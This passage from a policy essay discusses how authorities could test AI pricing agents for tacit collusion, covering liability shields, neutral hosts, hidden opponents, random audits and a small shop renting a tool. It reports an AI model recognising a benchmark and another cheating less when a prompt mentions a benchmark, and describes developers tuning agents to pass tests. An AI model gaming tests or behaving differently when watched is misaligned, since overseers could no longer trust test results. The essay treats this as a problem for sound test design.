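Firms would be more willing to test their agents if passing protected them from liability. A firm that paid for an honest test, followed the rules and was then surprised by its agent's behavior seems less blameworthy than one that never tested. Protection could also encourage firms to adopt useful software sooner.

Full immunity would make cheating on the test much more valuable. Suppose firms submit 1,000 agents, of which 100 are harmful, and the test passes 5 per cent of the harmful ones and 93 per cent of the rest. Harmful agents would receive 5 of the 842 passes, or 0.6 per cent. But if developers tuned half of the harmful agents to the test and 80 per cent of those passed, harmful agents would receive about 43 of 880 passes, or nearly 5 per cent. Immunity would then protect more than eight times as many harmful agents.

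The AI Act is a useful model because it treats fines and damages differently. A firm that follows the agreed sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, and under other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the system. But it still has to compensate anyone it harms.

Protection for a pricing agent could work similarly. A pass would shield the firm from fines for tacit collusion (if the law ever came to impose them) but not from claims by overcharged customers. The firm would lose the shield if:

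- it used a model, prompt or setting outside the tested range
- it hid failed attempts
- it ignored an alarm from its monitoring of live prices
- it or its agent made an agreement with a competitor

The shield should also expire after perhaps a year, since rivals will have changed their agents by then. The reward is modest, and a firm that expects no liability would gain little from it. Access to a marketplace may be a stronger incentive for such firms.

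### Testing rivals' agents together

The most realistic opponents for Alder's agent are the agents that Birch and the other shops use. But the shops can't simply swap prompts and cost data to build a joint test. Under European Commission guidelines, firms may be exchanging information unlawfully if they subscribe to a pricing tool that uses competitors' sensitive data, and the OECD cites similar guidance from the CMA.

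A neutral host could run the agents without showing any firm the others' prompts. Each firm would submit its agent in a sealed form that accepts a market history and returns a price. The host would use invented costs where possible, give each agent only the information it would have in the real market, and keep the logs.

The results can still reveal secrets. If there are two firms and the host publishes an average price of 1.80, a firm that charged 1.90 can work out that its rival charged 1.70. Even a pass or fail result can reveal something if a firm gets enough attempts. Each result distinguishes two possibilities, so 20 well-chosen submissions could in principle distinguish about a million. The host should therefore limit attempts, mix in decoy agents and change the set of rivals between submissions.

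Price-war results are especially sensitive. If Alder learns that Birch's agent matches every cut within a day, it has less reason to cut its prices in the real market, and the shops will have learned from the test how to collude. The host should run any retaliation probes itself and tell Alder only how Alder's own agent behaved. It should also delete the agents' notes afterwards so that no agent can carry what it learned about its rivals into real use.

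Opponents that an authority hides from developers can also be exposed during testing. If the candidate runs on a developer's servers, each prompt contains the opponents' latest prices, and the developer could work out an opponent's rule from its logs if the rule is simple. An opponent built on a commercial model also reveals its own prompt to that model's provider. The authority can run hidden opponents on its own computers, using models with downloadable weights, and require the developer not to keep logs of the test. Since it can't easily check whether the developer kept logs, it should replace some opponents after every use.

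Even a published description can spoil a test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays a post in which Andon Labs said that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the test as Vending-Bench. The model recalled from the paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. The authority should publish the general method and the retired opponents, but not the current opponents.

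Audits should be unannounced where possible. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in one test environment fell from 34 to 7 per cent when a prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed. The experiment wasn't about prices, and peralice calls it tentative.

### Dividing the work

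A reasonable scheme gives each organisation the part of the test it can do best:

1. The developer tests the model with a wide range of prompts, mostly against copies of itself and a public set of opponents. It publishes the average and worst results, along with the prompts that caused trouble, and warns customers before it changes the model.
2. The deployer tests the exact configuration it plans to use, in a market fitted to its own costs and customers. It records every attempt and registers the version that passed.
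3. The authority keeps the hidden opponents and runs a random sample of registered agents against them. It adds agents from markets where prices have risen unexpectedly.

The authority doesn't need to test every agent. If 5 per cent of registered agents would fail, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. That is enough to show the scheme has a problem, but in a register of 1,000 agents, the sample would miss most of the 50 that would fail.

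Random audits alone would also do little to deter small shops. Suppose a kettle costs $20 wholesale and the town has 100 potential customers a week. Full collusion would earn each of the four shops about $12,400 more a year. With 60 audits a year among 1,000 shops, each shop has a 6 per cent chance of an audit, so the fine would have to be about $207,000 for the expected penalty to match the gain. A fine that large could close the shop, and it would have to be imposed for a false test report, because the collusion itself may be lawful.

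It makes more sense to audit suppliers than the shops that use their tools. If 1,000 shops rent their tools from 20 suppliers, an authority that can run 60 tests a year can audit every supplier three times, but at most 60 of the shops. A supplier also has more to lose from a failure, since it could lose all its customers.

Developers and deployers may blame each other when an agent fails an audit. The authority can check who is responsible by running the developer's model with a standard prompt and the deployer's prompt with a different model. If the developer's model fails with both prompts but the other model passes, the developer should fix the model. If the deployer's prompt fails with both models, the prompt is the more likely cause. If only the original combination fails, the deployer should stop using it and the developer should warn other customers. Comparing all four combinations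 takes three extra tests, which would cost about $200 in model calls with the cheapest models under the 153-run rule.

### A small shop with a rented tool

Suppose Alder is a family business that pays $80 a month for a pricing tool. The tool's supplier built it on another company's language model. Alder can choose between "protect margins", "match the market" and "clear stock", but it can't see the prompt and doesn't know that two of its three local rivals rent the same tool.

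Alder can't carry out the deployer's part of the scheme because it lacks the prompt, the staff and any knowledge of its rivals' software. It couldn't afford a detailed simulation either. Andon Labs found that a one-year, single-agent run of Vending-Bench costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. If each agent in a four-agent market cost the same, 153 runs would cost about $64,000 with Sol and almost $500,000 with Astra.

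The supplier should therefore test the configuration on Alder's behalf. It wrote the prompt, controls the settings and can spread the cost across its customers. A plain pricing simulation of all three settings against five opponent pools, with 153 runs each, would take about 1.8 million model calls. With the cheapest models, this would cost roughly $1,100, or 55 cents per shop for a supplier with 2,000 customers. Even the $64,000 simulation would cost each shop only $32.

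The supplier also knows how often its customers compete with each other, so it can give copies of the tool the right weight in the opponent pool. To model local demand, it may need private sales data from several shops. It should use old data where possible, as the RealPage settlement requires for training, and keep the fitted market model away from the live tool. Otherwise the safety test could pass current information between competitors.

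Suppose "protect margins" fails when three or four shops in a town use it but passes when only one does. It would be safer for the supplier to change the setting for everyone or remove it than to limit it to one shop per town. With that limit, the supplier would be choosing pricing strategies for competing firms, which could look like the coordination the test is meant to prevent.

Alder would still have a small role. It should use only the tested settings and report major changes, such as a move into a new kind of product. If the tool lets Alder add its own instructions, an instruction such as "keep our prices in line with Birch" could take the agent outside the tested range. The supplier should block such instructions or test them first, and Alder should be responsible if it gets around the block.

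Exempting small shops like Alder from testing could leave a town's entire kettle market untested, because all the sellers there may be small. An exemption would be safer if it depended on how many competitors in the same town use the tool. Usually only the supplier knows this number, which is another reason to require the supplier to test.

The scheme works less well for a shopkeeper who builds an agent in an afternoon by connecting a language model to a website. Nobody has tested the configuration, nobody else knows it exists, and the model's developer may not realise it is setting prices. A free public test kit would help honest shopkeepers. To catch the others, the authority would have to rely on complaints and the prices it can see, so it would probably find a harmful agent only after customers had paid too much.
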